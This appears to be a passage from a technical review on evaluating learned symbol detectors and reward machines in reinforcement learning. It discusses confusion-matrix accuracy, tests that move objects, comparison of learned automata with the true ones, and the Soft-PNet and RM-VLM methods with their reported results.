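If we match symbols 1 to 5 to the rows in order, only 4 empty frames and 99 gem frames agree, for a raw accuracy of 10.3%. The best pairing matches symbol 3 with empty, 1 with pickaxe, 5 with door, 4 with lava, and 2, which the detector never outputs, with gem. That gives $588 + 96 + 95 + 98 = 877$ agreements, or 87.7%. A detector that always output the same symbol would score 60%.

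Most of the remaining errors are gem frames that share symbol 3 with the empty cells. Sharing a symbol doesn't matter for this task, because neither the gem nor an empty cell changes the machine state. Counting gem and empty as one event raises the accuracy to 97.6%.

Another detector might give the gem its own symbol (99 frames under symbol 2) but put 98 lava frames under symbol 5 with the door. Its best pairing would score $588 + 96 + 99 + 98 = 881$, or 88.1%, slightly more than the first detector. Yet it would be useless for the task, because the automaton would receive the same symbol for the door and the lava. The matrix shows this difference between the two detectors, but a single accuracy figure doesn't.

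Small entries in the matrix can matter too. The first detector reports lava in 6 of 600 empty frames. If these errors are independent, about 26% of episodes with 30 empty steps will include a false report of lava, which permanently moves the machine to a failure state. If all six come from one grid cell, every episode that crosses it is affected, so it helps to break the matrix down by grid cell. To measure how quickly such errors build up in a grid task with six objects to visit, Parac and Ardon flipped each true label with a probability of 0.5%, 2% or 5%. An ordinary machine lost track of its state in 15%, 46% and 75% of episodes, respectively.

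Bortolotti and colleagues also measure merging separately, using concept collapse, which is 0 when the model merges nothing. Two of their models scored 0.80 on the parity task, which is consistent with using two symbols for ten digits. SENN, the network that also reconstructs its input, scored 0.01, but its F1 score on the digits was only 0.49, so a detector can keep a full set of symbols and still assign them to the wrong things.

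One-to-one matching assumes that each learned symbol has a single counterpart in the true vocabulary. In Parac and Ardon's grid, the experts used separate symbols for three colours and two shapes, while a language model chose six combined symbols such as "red circle". Both vocabularies are valid, but their symbols can't be paired one to one. Parac and Ardon therefore wrote each generated symbol as a logical formula over the expert ones.

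### Moving the objects

The evaluator tests whether a symbol refers to an object or a place by freezing the detector, moving the objects, and recomputing the confusion matrix. If the door moves to an empty cell, a detector that has learned positions will output "empty" there and "door" at the old location. Swapping two objects is a harsher test, because such a detector will label each as the other. Irrelevant changes, such as a new floor colour, should not affect the matrix.

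The evaluator must keep the original pairing of symbols and events. Suppose the detector in the table has learned positions and someone swaps the door and the lava. With the original pairing, both rows score 0 and accuracy falls from 87.7% to 68.4%. Running the Hungarian algorithm again would exchange the names of symbols 4 and 5 and return accuracy to 87.7%. Letting the agent continue training after the swap also hides the problem, because the agent can learn the new positions and recover its reward.

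Training on many layouts makes it harder for a detector to memorise positions. In the grid experiments of Pannacci and colleagues, the items moved in every episode, so the detector's accuracy there is better evidence that it recognises the items. Parac and Ardon use only ten fixed layouts in two of their three worlds. Their held-out episodes have new random seeds but apparently the same ten layouts, and they report no test on any other layout. Their image classifier labels the grid with 100.0% accuracy, but it could do so partly by memorising where the objects are in each layout.

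### Comparing the automata

The learned automaton can be wrong even when the symbols are correct. Bortolotti and colleagues test a learned rule by feeding it the true concepts, reordered according to the matching, and scoring its predictions. An automaton can be tested the same way. In the example, the evaluator takes every short sequence of true events and replaces each event with the symbol it usually produces (1 for the pickaxe, 5 for the door, 4 for the lava, 3 for empty and the gem). The evaluator then runs the true automaton on the events and the learned one on the symbols, and compares their rewards.

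The true automaton for this task has four states. If the learned one has five, any difference between them must appear within $4 + 5 - 1 = 8$ steps, so there are at most $5^8 = 390{,}625$ sequences of that length to try. For larger automata, it is faster to run both at once and record which pairs of states they reach. There are at most 20 pairs here, and at most 240 if the true automaton has eight states and the learned one has 30.

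When the machines disagree, the comparison returns a short episode that a person can read. For example, if the training data never included a visit to the door before the pickaxe, the comparison might return "door, pickaxe", which the learned machine accepts as a finished task and the true one doesn't.

This comparison requires the true automaton, so it is mainly useful in test environments. Elsewhere, an evaluator can record the real rewards from deliberately unusual episodes and compare them with the learned machine's predictions.

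### What the joint methods reported

The table shows which of these checks the methods for learning events and automata together reported, besides the agent's reward:

| Work | Learned symbols against true events | Moved objects | Learned automaton against the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyde and Santos | none | not possible, since the agent sees only its position | number of states |
| Baert and colleagues | a picture of each subgoal to inspect | not applicable, since the block positions define the task | reported as correct on all five tasks |
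| Dewidar and Umili | none | none | none |
| Shehab and colleagues | exact match up to renaming | not possible, since each observation is a cell | exact match up to renaming |
| Krug and Neider | learned regions close to the true ones in the machines shown | not possible, since the agent sees coordinates | correct structure in the machines shown |

Only Dewidar and Umili reported reward and no other measure. Theirs is also the only joint method in the table tested on images of a grid, where moving the objects would have been an informative test.

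Counting the states in Hyde and Santos's machines doesn't test whether the triggers match the task, because a machine triggered by entering the coffee tile has as many states as one triggered by leaving it. Hyde and Santos argue that their machines are easy to interpret, and give the example of one that conveys the need to bring coffee to the office. But that machine is hand-written and has human names for its symbols. The solver's machine lists moves between grid cells, and someone still has to work out that one of them means "coffee".

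A2RL, which adds symbols when its automaton fails, comes closest to a test with moved objects. But its success rate on unseen maps measures the whole agent, so the low rate could be due to the detector, the policies or both.

### One labelled example per event

Labelled examples can show which learned symbol stands for which true symbol when rewards can't. When the automaton is known, very few may be needed. In the task of visiting $a$, $b$ and $c$ in any order, 24 maps from true to learned symbols predict every reward. A labelled picture of $a$ leaves 8 of them, and a picture of $b$ leaves 4, which differ only in how they map the two irrelevant symbols. This assumes that the detector assigns the same symbol to every picture of $a$, which a network doesn't have to do.

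Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, use one labelled picture per concept to classify images. Their network knows the rule that connects concepts to labels but has to learn the concepts. Two digits with the sum 10, for instance, could be 1 and 9, 2 and 8, or any of seven other ordered pairs, and the label alone can't decide between them. Their method, Soft-PNet, works as follows:

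1. Before training, a solver or generator stores a large set of valid combinations of concepts.
2. The network $f$ turns each image into a vector. The average vector of the labelled picture and some altered copies of it becomes the prototype $z_c$ of concept $c$.
3. The network's probability for a concept depends on how close the image is to its prototype:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x) - z_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert f(x) - z_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

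4. For each training example, the method keeps several stored combinations that fit the label. It scores each one by multiplying the probabilities of its concepts, and a random walk looks for better combinations.
5. The scores become weights, and training moves the network's probabilities towards the weighted average of the combinations. A second loss keeps images of the same concept close together.

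Suppose two images show digits that sum to 10. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.5 for 3 and 0.3 for 4, and the second image 0.5 for 6 and 0.4 for 7. If the method has kept only the pairs (3, 7) and (4, 6), their scores are $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$ and $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. Without any extra sharpening, their weights are 0.57 and 0.43. Training therefore moves the second image towards 7, although the network gave 6 a higher probability, because it also gave the first image a higher probability of being 3 than 4.

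They compared Soft-PNet with SoftG, which does a similar search without labelled pictures, and PNet+SL, which uses labelled pictures and a loss designed for each task. In the digit-sum task, training used only pairs that were both odd or both even, and the test used mixed pairs. The other tasks were to decide whether a 4×4 Sudoku board is valid and to classify scenes of coloured shapes by a logical pattern. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs:

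| Task | Method | Concepts correct | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | SoftG | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| | PNet+SL | 85.4% | 73.8% |
| | Soft-PNet | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| Sudoku | SoftG | 31.8% | 75.8% |
| | PNet+SL | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| | Soft-PNet | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| Coloured shapes | PNet+SL | 91.5% | 83.8% |
| | Soft-PNet | 90.3% | 81.6% |

The labelled pictures make the largest difference. On Sudoku, SoftG classified three quarters of the boards correctly but read fewer than a third of the digits correctly, so success on the task again did not show that the learned symbols had their intended meanings. Soft-PNet clearly beat PNet+SL only on the digit sums. On the other tasks, its advantages were speed (21.5 seconds per pass through the Sudoku data, compared with 43.4) and not needing a new loss for each task.

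Galván-López and colleagues also tested the method on Sudoku with parts removed. They call removing the prototypes the most damaging change, but in their results, storing a single combination instead of several did more damage. Removing the prototypes lowered the F1 score for boards from 88.5 to 32.0, while storing a single combination lowered it to 2.7. The version without prototypes still read 90.0% of the digits, compared with 27.1% for a baseline that had several combinations but no labelled pictures. It may therefore have kept some benefit from the labels, for example through the second loss.

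None of these experiments involved an agent or a learned automaton. If the reward machine is known, the stored combinations could be sequences of symbols that produce the recorded rewards. If it is unknown, the method has no fixed rule for deciding which sequences are valid, because some automaton fits almost any labelling. The prototypes would still identify the symbols, but they wouldn't supply that rule.

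Prototypes give the events names, but the designer has to list the events in advance. A learner without a vocabulary doesn't need this list. An event missing from the list still gets the symbol of the nearest prototype, because the probabilities must add up to 1. For example, if the designer leaves out the pit, it may be labelled "lava". A single example can also teach the wrong feature. If the map is fixed and the door is at (1, 3), a prototype made from a picture of the agent at the door could represent either the door or the position. Prototypes would also struggle with a door that looks different in another room, or with an event such as picking up an object, which may not be visible in a single frame.

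### A vocabulary from a written description

Parac and Ardon's RM-VLM gets its symbols from a text description of the scene and the tasks, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle." From this description, the vision-language model Gemma-4-31B writes one list of symbols for all the tasks and a reward machine for each task. The same model then labels recorded images by answering one question per symbol, such as whether the drawer is open. In the grid, each question comes with two reference pictures, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no, so this method also uses a few labelled examples. A small network learns to predict these labels, and the agent uses that network while it acts.

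The experiments cover 12 tasks in three worlds: an 8×8 grid with six coloured shapes; a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube; and a first-person 3D room with six objects to pick up. In the 3D room, the events are pickups, which a single image doesn't show. The model therefore processes a whole episode and predicts when each object disappears, and the system moves each predicted time to the nearest pickup action within four frames.

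The model labelled 99.6% of the grid images correctly. In the 3D room, events occur in only about 1% of frames, so overall accuracy means little, but the model found 97.0% of the events. The robot scenes were harder, with an average accuracy of 85.7%. Accuracy was 74.6% for "drawer open" and 59.0% for "window fully open". The window was fully open in 36.1% of frames, so the model did worse on that event than always answering "no", which would have been right 63.9% of the time.

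Because of such errors, the system tracks probabilities over machine states, and each update accounts for how often the model is wrong. Based on the reported figures, the model labels about 40% of fully open windows "fully open", along with 30% of the others, so one such label multiplies the odds that a window is fully open by only about 1.3. The system also uses facts about the world. In the grid, every object has a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" without a shape is suspicious. In Parac and Ardon's worked example, such a report leaves a probability of 0.94 that the agent hasn't reached a red object, while "red" and "circle" together give a probability of 0.84 that it has.

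The table compares success rates over five runs. The second column is the best of three methods without a reward machine, two of which ask a vision-language model to judge progress or success on the whole task:

| Task | Best method without a machine | RM-VLM | Same system with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: sequence | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: repeated sequence | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
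| Grid: six objects, ordered by colour | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Grid: sequence, avoiding triangles | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Robot: open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Robot: close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Robot: cube in drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Robot: cube in drawer, open window | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 3D room: sequence | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3D room: six objects, ordered by colour | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
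| 3D room: sequence, avoiding boxes | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3D room: ball, box, ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Labelling errors clearly reduced success on only one task, closing and locking the drawer and window. Parac and Ardon attribute this to the model's difficulty in recognising when the drawer and window are closed. But a different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on that task with the same labels, so the effect of the errors also depends on the policy learner. On the two tasks that require an open window, policies did as well with the model's labels as with true ones, although the model labelled "window fully open" less accurately than any other symbol. Policy success is therefore a poor measure of label quality here too.

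In these experiments, experts wrote the symbols, machines and facts about the world that the policies used. A separate test of the language model's own versions compared the label sequences, up to 15 steps long, that complete each task. Its machines matched the experts' in 114 of 120 runs, and the other six were malformed, for example because one input could lead to two different states. When the model wrote a single machine instead of smaller ones for independent subtasks, it failed every run on three of the four robot tasks, even with the experts' symbols. These results are encouraging, but the descriptions state the order of the steps explicitly, so the model mostly has to translate them. No policy was trained on a machine and symbols that both came from the language model.

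RM-VLM needs more human input than Soft-PNet, because a person has to describe the task as well as what each object looks like. The tracking can also fail if the estimated error rates are far from the true ones. In the grid task with six objects and 5% of labels flipped, success fell from 0.52 to 0.00 when the assumed error rate was twice the true rate.

The tracking also treats the errors at different steps as independent, which is unlikely for a vision-language model. If it mistakes a half-open window for a fully open one, it will probably make the same mistake in the next frame. With the rates in the worked example (90% of true events reported, 5% false reports), one report multiplies the odds by 18. Two reports multiply them by 324, even if the second repeats the first mistake.

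A written vocabulary can also leave out something that matters. Suppose that stepping on a certain tile cancels the agent's progress, but the description doesn't mention it. The language model then has no information that would lead it to create a symbol for the tile, and the recorded data contain no rewards that could show that the machine is wrong. A joint learner could find the tile from the rewards, but it would return an unnamed symbol that might refer only to that cell.
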